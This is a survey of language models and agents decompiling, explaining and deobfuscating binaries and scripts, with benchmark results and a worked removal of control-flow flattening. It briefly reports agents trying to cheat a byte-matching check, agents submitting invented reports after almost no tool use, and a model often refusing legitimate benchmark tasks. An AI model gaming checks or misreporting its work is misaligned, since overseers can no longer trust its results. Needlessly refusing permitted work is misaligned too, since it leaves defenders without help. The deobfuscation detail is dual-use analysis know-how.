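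*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models understood two unfamiliar programs, with each report graded on seven points. When the decompiler tool returned the original source instead of pseudocode, the average score rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no statistically significant gain as a group.

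### Rewriting a function as source

Tests of decompilation usually ask whether the recovered code compiles and then passes the original function's tests. LLM4Decompile, from 2024, was an early language model trained for this task. *SK2Decompile* (2025) compares it with three later models on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed:

| Model | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
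|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 67 | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| Idioms | 71 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini, a general model | 67 | 61 | 50 | 50 |
| SK2Decompile | 87 | 71 | 61 | 58 |

LLM4Decompile and GPT-5-mini tie at O0, but at O3 GPT-5-mini, the general model, passes almost twice as often. SK2Decompile uses one model to recover the code's structure and another to choose names. AutoDecompiler has since come close to a perfect score on similarly small tasks, but only with the compiler and decompiler used in its training.

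Kohli and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026, with 500 C functions compiled for nine processor types. These are the shares that passed:

| Method | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 | Os |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile, reading assembly | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LLM4Decompile, reading pseudocode | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| SK2Decompile | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| FidelityGPT | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
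| Agent4Decompile | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

SK2Decompile's scores are much lower here than on HumanEval. The functions and processors are different, and the pseudocode came from Ghidra, whereas SK2Decompile was trained on pseudocode from IDA Pro.

FidelityGPT and Agent4Decompile are methods of prompting a general model, here Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download. FidelityGPT asks the model to find and correct distortions in the pseudocode. Agent4Decompile sends code back to the model if the code fails to parse, compile or run correctly. These scores are not an upper limit for 2026, because Kohli and colleagues did not test either method with a leading commercial model.

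Many of the failures happened before any test could run. At O3, only 60% of Agent4Decompile's functions compiled and could be called as the original program calls them, and 54% passed the tests. The usual problem was a wrong signature, such as a missing argument, which a programmer may be able to fix quickly.

To compare inputs, Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the same 50 stripped functions in different forms:

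| Input | Passed at O0 | Passed at O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes, written as hexadecimal | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Ghidra's intermediate representation | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Assembly | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Pseudocode | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pseudocode, plus one round of compiler errors | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With optimization, the model succeeded on nine fewer functions when it read assembly but only three fewer when it read pseudocode. The decompiler had evidently already undone some of the compiler's changes. Models that reason before answering may also be less sensitive to the optimization level, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026).

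The best output language is sometimes different from the original. When Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma programs written in Rust, 1% of its Rust versions and 10% of its C versions passed after one round of compiler errors. For programs written in Fortran, 11% of its Fortran versions and 29% of its C versions passed. But most of the Rust code compiled and failed only because its signature was wrong, so the 1% understates how much of the logic the model recovered.

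Whole programs are much harder because a single wrong function can spoil the result. If each function independently has a 0.9 probability of being right, a program of 20 functions is entirely right only 12% of the time. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), the best combination, IDA Pro with Qwen3.5-Plus, produced code that recompiled for 73.8% of programs. Only 22.3% of those reproduced any of the original program's behavior, and 1.2% printed exactly the same output. The choice of decompiler made a much larger difference than the choice of language model. Replacing IDA Pro with RetDec cut the share that reproduced any behavior from 22.3% to 1.1%.

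### Explaining code and finding flaws

In *OASIF*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe and reason about 30 functions, each in its original form and in four versions obfuscated with OLLVM. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with experts' answers.

| Model | Original | Substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
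| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 59.8 |

All four models lost less than 10 points when the three obfuscations were combined. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Wang and colleagues kept the names of variables and called functions in their obfuscated code. They also tested only 30 functions, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on flattened code than on the original, although flattening is unlikely to make code easier to explain.

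Wang and colleagues also tested code from commercial virtualizing protectors, using a benchmark of individually virtualized instructions built by Li, Jia and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the meaning of 73% of the instructions from Code Virtualizer, 61% from VMProtect 3.5 and 41% from Themida 3.0.7. An accuracy of 61% would rarely be enough to recover a whole function. If the errors were independent, the model would get ten instructions in a row right less than 1% of the time.

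Finding flaws differs from summarizing code, because a correct summary can fail to mention the one missing check that makes a function vulnerable. According to *VulDec*, tools that find flaws in source code often do worse or fail on decompiled code. VulDec therefore has a language model rewrite the binary as source before another model looks for flaws. The first model may, however, repair or remove the flaw while tidying the code.

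Agents can also search a binary directly. An agent is a language model that can use tools, read the results and decide what to do next. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave agents Ghidra and other analysis tools. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 49% of the tasks. The benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists 37% for Opus 4.5.

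The strongest models can find flaws that nobody planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a 2026 case in which the model reverse-engineered a system component of an up-to-date mobile device and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

None of these results measures how much obfuscation reduces a model's ability to find flaws. For that, a tester would need to build the same flawed program with and without obfuscation, along with a patched version of each build to measure false alarms.

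### One prompt or an agent

Doria and colleagues compared the two approaches. In one, agents used IDA Pro to choose which functions to read. In the other, the models received the whole program in a single prompt. The agents could not run the program or use a debugger.

Including IDA Pro's pseudocode in the prompt raised the six open-weight models' average score by 2.73 points out of seven on one program and 1.37 on the other. Gemma 4 31B went from 3.2 to 6.8 on the first program, so its failures as an agent had come more from navigation than from reading code. The three commercial models did not improve significantly as a group. Including disassembly in the prompt did not significantly improve the average across all nine models.

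GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, run as agents, did about as well as the ten best of 48 human analysts. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the analysts took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The test used only two small programs, so it is weak evidence of how the models would do on large or heavily obfuscated ones.

Some programs are also too long to analyze in a single prompt. In a study of 4,000 real binaries divided into groups, the share with pseudocode too long for a model with a million-token limit ranged from 1.9% to 39.1% by group. Disassembly was about twice as long as pseudocode. Obfuscation usually adds code, so it would push more programs over the limit.

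Other benchmarks also let the agent run the program. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave agents disassemblers, debuggers and five minutes to find an input that a program would accept. Half of the 12 main tasks were straightforward. The harder half included opaque predicates, data that stays encrypted until the program runs, and programs written in Rust and Go.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
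|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The two halves are different programs, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of obfuscation alone. But it suggests that tools don't remove the difficulty for weaker models.

Giving models more time may not help either. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models on 88 puzzles in which the agent had to recover a hidden text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.4%. Failures were concentrated at the stages that required understanding the program's logic. Larger budgets or instructions to keep going rescued only 10–15% of the failed runs they targeted.

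Benchmark results even a few months old can badly underestimate what an analyst with a current model can do. In August 2026, Spence and colleagues concluded that agents still struggled with binaries. On their benchmark, SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI then reported 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and noze gives its score within four attempts as 99.2%.

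SRE-Bench mixes ordinary and protected programs, so the 88.0% does not measure performance on obfuscated code alone. Vals AI, which publishes results for the benchmark, isolates the effect of the protection by comparing protected programs only with optimized, stripped and statically linked versions, the form to which the protection was applied.

Obfuscation can make analysis more expensive even when an agent succeeds. Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a program obfuscated with Tigress and found that heavy obfuscation greatly increased computing cost and time. Evaluations of agents should therefore report budget and cost along with success rate.

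### Checking an answer

1. **Demand addresses.** Ask for the address of the instructions behind each claim, then look them up. In Doria and colleagues' study, 17 runs scored zero, and in 12 of them the agent had made at most two useful tool calls. It still handed in a full report. Missing or irrelevant addresses expose this kind of invention, though an agent can also cite the right instructions and misread them.

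2. **Run the recovered code against the original.** Give both the same inputs and compare return values, output and any memory they change. Malware should run only in an isolated environment. If the model saw some test results while revising its code, use new tests for the final check. For a reported flaw, ask for an input that triggers it and try that input on the original program. CrackMeBench uses a similar check for programs that turn a username into a serial number: the agent's script has to work for usernames it has never seen.

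3. **Choose inputs that are likely to expose errors.** Suppose a model recovers `motion` from O2 code but leaves out the check for an empty array. The recovered function then goes through the loop once even when `n` is zero. If the tester draws `n` at random from 0 to 99, only 1% of inputs can expose the error. The chance that 100 independent tests all miss it is

   0.99^100 = 0.37

Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 random tests, but a single test with `n` = 0 would probably find the error. Tests should therefore include zero, negative numbers, the largest and smallest allowed values, and inputs that make the program take each branch. Random testing will almost never find an error that appears for only one value of a 32-bit number, which is one input in about 4.3 billion.

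4. **Compare the machine code if possible.** Recompile the recovered function with the original compiler and settings, then compare the bytes. A match is strong evidence, but Kohli and colleagues' version of this check ignores addresses that the linker fills in, so the tester still has to confirm that calls reach the right functions. A mismatch proves little. Only 22% of Agent4Decompile's functions matched, although 58% passed their tests.

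5. **Repeat with names removed.** Replace function and variable names with neutral labels and ask the same question in a new session. Suppose a function called `check_signature` always returns 1, meaning "valid". A model that trusts the name may report that the program verifies signatures. If its answer changes when the function becomes `f1`, the name was influencing the first answer. A second test can replace text strings as well. Some variation between runs is normal, so each version needs several runs.

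6. **Ask without the binary.** Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could produce some of the hidden texts from public puzzles given only the puzzle's description. If a model can answer without seeing the program, its success is not evidence that it can analyze the code. A newly written program is a better test.

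## Using language models to remove obfuscation

Removing obfuscation means producing a simpler program that behaves exactly like the original, so one wrong condition can make the result incorrect. An explanation of obfuscated code, by contrast, can skip details and still be useful.

The work usually takes several rounds, because protected programs often combine transformations. In each round, the analyst or agent:

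1. identifies a transformation, such as a dispatcher loop;
2. chooses a rule-based tool or a language model to undo it;
3. rewrites the code;
4. tests the new version against the old one;
5. analyzes the result again, in case another layer has become visible.

In *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), the abstract of a Recon talk, Altamura and Blazytko argue that models still don't understand obfuscated code perfectly, but that agents can now query decompilers, write scripts, patch the binary and start again on their own. Benkraouda and colleagues found something similar in their puzzles. Successful runs moved on from analysis to building a solver instead of reanalyzing the binary, and failed runs did not make this shift.

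### Recovering the order of blocks

Here is `motion` after flattening, with arbitrary state numbers and one fake block:

```c
int sum = 0, i = 0, next = 73;
while (1) {
    switch (next) {
    case 12: return sum;
    case 41: sum += arr[i] + foo * (bar + 3); i++; next = 73; break;
    case 58: sum -= arr[i]; next = 41; break;
    case 73: next = (i < n) ? 90 : 12; break;
    case 90: next = (i * (i + 1) % 2 == 0) ? 41 : 58; break;
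    }
}
```

The order of the cases means nothing. The values of `next` give the real order:

| State | What the block does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 73 (start) | Tests for the end of the array | 90 if `i < n`, otherwise 12 |
| 90 | Tests whether *i*(*i* + 1) is even | 41 if it is, otherwise 58 |
| 41 | Adds to `sum` and increases `i` | 73 |
| 58 | Subtracts from `sum` | 41 |
| 12 | Returns `sum` | None |

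Since *i*(*i* + 1) is always even, state 90 always leads to 41 and the program never reaches 58. States 73, 90 and 41 then form a loop that runs while `i < n`, and state 12 is its exit. Without the dispatcher, `next` and the fake block, the function is:

```c
int sum = 0, i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    sum += arr[i] + foo * (bar + 3);
    i++;
}
return sum;
```

Existing tools can handle this example without a language model. D810, a rule-based tool that works inside IDA Pro's decompiler, can trace the dispatcher variable and rebuild the control-flow graph if it has a rule for the obfuscator's pattern. GooMBA simplifies mixed Boolean-arithmetic and uses a solver to confirm that each new expression equals the old one. A language model is more useful when a customized obfuscator doesn't match these tools' rules, but its rewrite isn't guaranteed to be equivalent to the original code.

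### BinDeobfBench

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* presents BinDeobfBench, a benchmark for this task built from 2,092 C and C++ programs, each solving a different programming problem. It applies six transformations to them: bogus control flow, instruction substitution, flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic, opaque predicates, and immediate moves, which split a simple assignment into several steps. The 63 possible combinations, four processor types and four optimization levels give 2,108,736 obfuscated programs, although the total is given elsewhere in the paper as 1,564,816 binaries. The models received pseudocode, with 500 functions sampled for each configuration.

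The semantic score combines two measurements:

score = 0.55 × embedding similarity + 0.45 × overlap

A language model produces the embeddings of the original and recovered pseudocode. The overlap is the number of parameters, global variables, function calls and return values that the two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either version.

Neither part of the score tests what the code does. Suppose a model recovers `motion` but adds 5 instead of 3 to `bar`. The parameters and the returned variable are the same, so the overlap is 1. With an embedding similarity of 0.98, the score is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.99, even though the function returns the wrong sum for most inputs.

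The table averages the published results for each transformation applied alone, on 64-bit x86 at O0. Reading effort is Halstead effort, which is calculated from the number and variety of operators and operands. The original code's reading effort was 7.75 on the same scale.

| Output | Semantic score | Reading effort (×10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code, unchanged | 71.6 | 25.7 |
| ChatDEOB, fine-tuned for deobfuscation | 78.2 | 12.2 |
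| Qwen3 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| ReCopilot, trained for binary analysis | 74.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.9 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7 | 8.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 69.2 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1 | 9.8 |
| CodeLlama | 68.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.0 | 11.4 |

Six of the nine general and binary-analysis models had lower semantic scores than the unchanged obfuscated code. That code should be equivalent to the original, so a measure of equivalence would give it 100. The score mostly measures resemblance, so it can reward a model for leaving the code unchanged. On bogus control flow, for example, ReCopilot's output had a reading effort of 19.57, against 19.59 for its input. The score can also penalize correct simplifications. GooMBA checks its simplifications with a solver, but its semantic score on mixed Boolean-arithmetic was 64.3, below the unchanged code's 73.7.

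With all six transformations combined, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9, ChatDEOB 58.3 and ReCopilot 54.6. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning matters more as more obfuscation is added. The results for single transformations are less clear. On flattening alone, GPT-4o scored 78.2, ahead of both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (72.2) and o1 (65.4).

On flattening, D810's output had the lowest reading effort of any method and a text similarity to the original of 83%, compared with 49% for the best language model. But neither rule-based tool could process combined transformations, and both did badly on 500 functions that the researchers had taken from published malware source code and obfuscated. On those functions, ChatDEOB had the highest semantic score, and DeepSeek-R1 cut reading effort by about 60%.

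### Fine-tuned models and agents

The original ChatDEOB (2024) was GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to undo flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic and opaque predicates. BinDeobfBench rebuilt it on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and trained it on separate programs from the same collection.

ChatDEOB's lead therefore shows the value of training on familiar kinds of code and obfuscation. On immediate moves it scored 85.0, while every other model scored below the unchanged code's 60.8. The benchmark does not test ChatDEOB on an obfuscator it never saw, and the similarity model BinShot failed that kind of test after training on OLLVM. *Toward efficient deobfuscation via large language models* reports that a newer fine-tuned model, LLM4DOBF, outperformed other language models on complex Tigress and OLLVM code.

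ALFREDO is an agent-based framework for deobfuscation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* cites it but does not test it, so the benchmark doesn't show how much an agent gains from running tools and correcting its own rewrites.

### Step-by-step prompting

BinDeobfBench's models date from 2024 and 2025. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT5 and four other models. Its prompts guide the model through much the same steps as the `motion` example: find the dispatcher and its variable, list the transitions, rebuild the loops, remove branches that never run, and delete leftover variables.

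The table shows results for programs that Tigress obfuscated with both flattening and opaque predicates. Graph similarity is 100% when the recovered control-flow graph is identical to the original. Output similarity compares the text that the original and recovered programs print. "Failed" means that the recovered program did not compile or run.

| Model | Graph similarity, simple → step-by-step prompt | Output similarity, simple → step-by-step prompt |
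|---|---|---|
| GPT5 | 81.6% → 100% | 76.8% → 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 51.2% → 85.8% | 61.4% → 90.4% |
| Qwen-3 Max | 48.3% → 82.1% | 53.6% → 87.3% |
| o3 | 21.8% → 70.6% | failed → 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B | failed → 70.6% | failed → 79.1% |

All five models improved. The prompts asked for intermediate steps, but they also included examples of common opaque predicates and explained why each is always true or false. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this added information.

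The test set had only 12 programs, and they were also easy to recognize, among them quicksort, binary search and Dijkstra's algorithm. The researchers removed names and comments, but a model that recognizes quicksort can write a clean version from memory without deobfuscating the code it was given. The models also received C source or LLVM's intermediate representation, so they didn't have to deal with the errors and loss of information that decompilation introduces.

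A second experiment raised the number of opaque branches from 0 to 40. On the nine simpler programs, GPT5's output similarity hardly changed, while o3 produced no valid program with more than 20 branches. On the three complex programs, GPT5's similarity was steady up to 20 branches but had fallen below 80% at 40. QwQ-32B failed with more than 10. A model's success on a lightly obfuscated function is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a heavily obfuscated one.

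### Adding symbolic execution

In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) gave models a program's code along with facts about its behavior. The facts came from KLEE, a symbolic execution tool that lists the condition for each path through a program and finds an input that satisfies it. For a function that returns *x* + 1 when *x* is positive and *x* − 1 otherwise, KLEE would report the conditions *x* > 0 and *x* ≤ 0, with an input such as 5 for the first.

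They fine-tuned each model twice, with and without these facts, on obfuscated versions of 170 C programs. The results for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the three models, come from 32 or 33 test programs per transformation:

| Transformation | Compiled, without → with KLEE | Semantic score, without → with KLEE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic encoding | 93.8% → 96.9% | 86.1 → 94.7 |
| Branch encoding | 84.8% → 93.9% | 76.8 → 83.6 |
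| Flattening | 75.8% → 87.9% | 71.8 → 79.0 |
| Opaque predicates | 75.0% → 78.1% | 61.7 → 68.0 |

The semantic score rose in all 12 combinations of model and transformation. The compilation success rate rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Codestral's rate on flattened code, for instance, fell from 93.9% to 84.8%.

This semantic score doesn't prove equivalence either. It compares how many test cases KLEE generates for the original and recovered programs. If a model changed *x* + 1 to *x* + 2 in the example, KLEE would still find two paths and the score would be 100.

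A bigger problem for practical use is that Feng and Saha ran KLEE on the unobfuscated source, which an analyst would not have. Running KLEE on the obfuscated program is much harder. Mohseni and colleagues cite a case in which flattening and virtualization increased a solver's time from 7.5 to 438 seconds. The gains show that correct facts about a program's paths can help a fine-tuned model, but not that an analyst could obtain those facts.

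### Scripts

Scripts are easier to deobfuscate than binaries. A website delivers JavaScript as source text, so the model doesn't depend on a decompiler to find functions and variables. Scripts also call the browser's built-in functions by name, so a script must contain those names or the code that decodes them. An analyst can run that decoding code separately, then test the recovered script by running it, whereas decompiled pseudocode usually won't run without repairs.

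*CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to detect malicious JavaScript. The system targets Obfuscator.IO, which moves a script's text strings into a table and replaces each one with a call that looks it up. In a simplified example, `console["log"]("Hello World!")` becomes `console[getString(438)](getString(442))`.

CASCADE uses a language model, Gemini, only to identify the three functions that store the table of strings, put it in order and fetch strings from it. A JavaScript engine then runs those functions in isolation, and a compiler replaces each lookup with the result. Rule-based tools can also find the functions, but a trivial change such as writing `!false` for `true` may defeat them.

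In tests on obfuscated versions of ordinary scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right functions in 11,604 of 11,740 files (98.8%). The headline figure of 99.56% excludes 85 files for which the model gave no answer, mostly because they exceeded its token limit. The second stage had a success rate of 98.93%, which counts any run that finished within a minute without crashing, whether or not the recovered strings were correct. It recovered 945 strings per file on average, in 2.3 seconds.

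Jiang and colleagues designed CASCADE so that the model does not write the recovered code, because one arithmetic error could reverse a condition. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning reached a program's correct output, "world hello", but its final answer was "hello world". CASCADE's narrower design avoids such mistakes, but it does not undo flattening or handle other obfuscators.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found a related problem in Claude Opus 4.6. The string table of an obfuscated physics simulation contained misleading names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. The model copied wrong names into its code in all 12 runs of one experiment, including runs where it was instructed to check each name against the mathematics. Yet in most of the runs scored for this, it described the force correctly in a comment.

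Asking for a fresh implementation instead of a deobfuscated version cut the error rate from 100% to 20% on this program and to zero on a pathfinding program. The study covers only two programs, and its author scored the comments without blinding. Still, it gives a reason to check names separately, because equivalence tests would not catch misleading names.

### Virtualized code

Published results for virtualized binaries cover only parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on single virtualized instructions. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation*, trained BERT, a small language model, to label each block of code as a dispatcher, a handler, or an entry to or exit from the interpreter. The model was 99.8% accurate on programs virtualized with Tigress.

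An analyst can use these labels to decide where to look, but they don't show what the bytecode does. The accuracy may also be misleading. The researchers inserted marker calls to carry the labels from the intermediate representation into the assembly, and the paper does not mention removing them before training. If the markers stayed in, the model could have gotten the labels directly from them. The paper also doesn't describe assigning all of a program's blocks to either the training or the test data.

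*Deobfuscating two JS obfuscators (VM bytecode + control-flow flattening) with Claude Code*, a post on the 0x00sec forum, reports that an agent removed all nine layers of protection from a virtualized script in one pass, including encrypted bytecode and shuffled instruction codes. Much of the work consisted of recording what the interpreter did at its dispatcher, which avoided the need to understand about 1,500 lines of interpreter code. A single case doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows how much an agent can gain from running the program.

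### Typical failures

| Failure | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong code | A function for a tree's height adds the heights of its two branches instead of taking the larger | Compare outputs on varied inputs |
| Dropped branch | A model mistakes `i < n` for a fake condition and deletes the loop's exit | Account for every transition in the state table |
| Exhausted context | Gemini gave no answer for 2.3% of the most heavily obfuscated files in CASCADE's test | Count missing answers as failures |

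The tree example comes from Mohseni and colleagues. The wrong function compiles, looks tidy, and returns the right height if no node in the tree has more than one child, so a test needs a tree that branches to catch the error. Missing headers and incomplete type definitions were also common, but they are less dangerous because the compiler reports them.

Context failures are probably more common in practice than in these studies. BinDeobfBench excludes source files longer than 8,000 tokens, and Feng and Saha removed programs that exceeded a model's input limit or had too many paths for KLEE. Agents can read a program in pieces, but this can take many tokens. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites a study of 104 binaries that used 100 to 500 million tokens per model, or roughly 1 to 5 million per binary.

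Splitting a function into blocks also removes information the model needs. Block 41 of the flattened `motion`, for example, contains no sign that it belongs to a loop. If a script extracts the state table first, the model can read the whole order of execution in five lines, then process the blocks one at a time.

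## Judging whether obfuscation still protects a program

An obfuscator is worth using if it makes a program take more time, money or skill to understand than the result is worth to the person trying, even if some analysts still succeed. Software companies and malware authors both rely on this, so a language model that makes analysis easier hurts the companies but helps defenders against malware.

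### What theory rules out

No obfuscator can hide a secret that the program reveals when it runs. For example, calling `motion` with `foo` set to 1, `bar` set to 0 and an array containing a single zero returns 3, the constant in its source. The most one could ask is that the obfuscated code reveal nothing more than such test runs do.

Barak and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The core of the proof uses two long random strings, *a* and *b*, and two programs:

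- C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes a program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get 1, however scrambled the code is. Someone who can only test them on chosen inputs couldn't tell C from a program that always returns 0 without guessing *a*, which has 2^128 possible values if it is 128 bits long. The code therefore reveals something that test runs don't. A further step merges C and D into one program.

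Indistinguishability obfuscation has a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no one should be able to tell efficiently which of them an obfuscated copy came from. For example, it would hide whether an obfuscated copy of `motion` came from the O0 or O2 version, if the two were padded to equal length. It does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build it from established cryptographic assumptions, but such constructions are far too slow for ordinary software.

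Neither result shows how much work it takes to break a real program. Barak and colleagues designed their programs to defeat obfuscation, so a typical license check could still be hard to analyze.

### What protection costs an agent

The best measurements of how much effort obfuscation adds to analysis come from SRE-Bench, for which Spence and colleagues wrote their own protection software. They assume that the analyst controls the machine and accept that the processor must eventually receive readable instructions, so they aim only to make analysis take more effort. For example, a simple protector looks for a debugger and exits if it finds one, which an analyst can defeat by deleting the check. In SRE-Bench, the result of the check is used to calculate the decryption key, so running the program under a debugger produces a wrong key and useless code, and there is no separate check to delete.

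The scores below are averages out of six tasks, for programs with the same build settings. The cost comparison covers all protected and all unprotected programs except firmware.

| Model | Score, unprotected | Score, protected | Cost per task solved, unprotected | Cost per task solved, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
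| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

Protection stopped Claude Fable 5.1 almost completely, but raised GPT-6 Astra's costs by only about half. GPT-6 Astra solved tasks on protected programs at a lower cost per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier, did on unprotected ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also performed strongly. In tests without safeguards or budget limits, it fully solved 82.1% of SRE-Bench's programs on the first attempt and 98.1% within four attempts.

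A program's size and originality can affect the cost of analyzing it more than its protection does. Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol three unprotected compression programs. A new program of about 1,100 lines cost $0.90 to analyze, and a lightly modified version of a public compressor cost $2.19. A full-size original program cost $31.45, about 35 times as much as the smaller new program. SRE-Bench's programs average about 17,000 lines, so a commercial product with millions of lines could cost far more to analyze in full. But an attacker who wants only one algorithm may not need to analyze the rest.

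A successful attempt is also less useful to an attacker who can't recognize it. GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69 of the 262 programs. The benchmark distinguished them using a private grader, but an attacker would need another way to check.

### Rebuilt games

In a "matching" decompilation, hobbyists rebuild the source code of an old video game so that it compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this requirement gives AI agents a pass-or-fail test they can repeat for hours without supervision.

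These projects used to take several people years. In October 2026 the operator of decomp.dev, which tracked them, announced that the site was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the operator as saying that AI had broken the community side of the work, because people were using it to finish volunteers' projects in rival copies or were rushing out barely working versions. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* specifies that the closure applies to the site's public index.

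One of the largest projects shows why the check matters. Heumann and several collaborators set agents to work on a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026) identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). According to Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), four agents covered about 80% of the game in the first month. The game started and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read, but the agents had invented some of the logic, left some out and guessed data layouts wrongly. The team then added an automatic comparison with the original, which the agents at first tried to cheat. After three months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte.

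Tom's Hardware reports that Heumann put the project's token cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. Neither figure includes the team's own time.

Other projects show roughly how much time and skill AI can save. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes Lewis's work on *Snowboard Kids 2*. According to Willison, the matched share of the game's code rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025. Lewis then let Claude Code work unattended, and the share reached 45% in 15 days, about 20 times the earlier pace. That pace was unlikely to last, because the agent took the simplest functions first. At Quesma, someone with no experience of binary formats used Claude Code to rebuild a small game made for a discontinued type of Mac. But many of the best-known successes of 2026 finished work that volunteers had been doing for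 five or six years, so the time spent using AI understates the total effort.

The games were apparently compiled but not obfuscated. Lewis's target, for example, was C code probably built with an old version of GCC. Matching works because anyone with the right compiler and settings can reproduce the compiler's output. If the program had been obfuscated, they would also have to reproduce the obfuscator's random choices, or compare only the programs' behavior. The rebuilt games are therefore strong evidence that shipping only the binary no longer protects a program much, but weak evidence about whether obfuscation does.

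### What defenders gain

SRE-Bench includes harmless imitations of malware, half of them in protected builds. The agent must write a tool that removes six kinds of simulated infection without damaging legitimate data. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of 6 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06, while no other model scored above 0.45. Real malware may behave differently, but the task is similar to the cleanup a company needs after an infection.

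Documented field cases provide more evidence of what agents can do than of how many hours or dollars the work takes. Cisco Talos, a security research group, had an agent document all 1,165 entries in the instruction table of the interpreter that runs some old Visual Basic programs. The agent combined examples from a real program with the interpreter's code. Talos judged the resulting reference impractical to build by hand. Analysts can reuse it on other programs for that interpreter, but a virtualizing protector can renumber its instructions in every build, making such a reference useless.

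Doria and colleagues compared agents with people using an "understanding rate", the score divided by the time taken. But their human data came from an earlier study by Basque and colleagues, in which people worked with language models, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a model saves an analyst who would otherwise work without one.

Even at a low price per program, analyzing all new malware with a language model would be expensive. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. At GPT-6 Astra's average of $13.50 per program, analyzing every one would cost about $9.9 million a day. If a similarity model could group the samples so that an agent had to examine only one in 1,000, the daily cost would fall to about $9,900. The robustness of similarity models therefore matters even when a language model does the detailed analysis.

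Refusals can slow defenders too. The public version of GPT-6 Astra often refused SRE-Bench's tasks on safety grounds.

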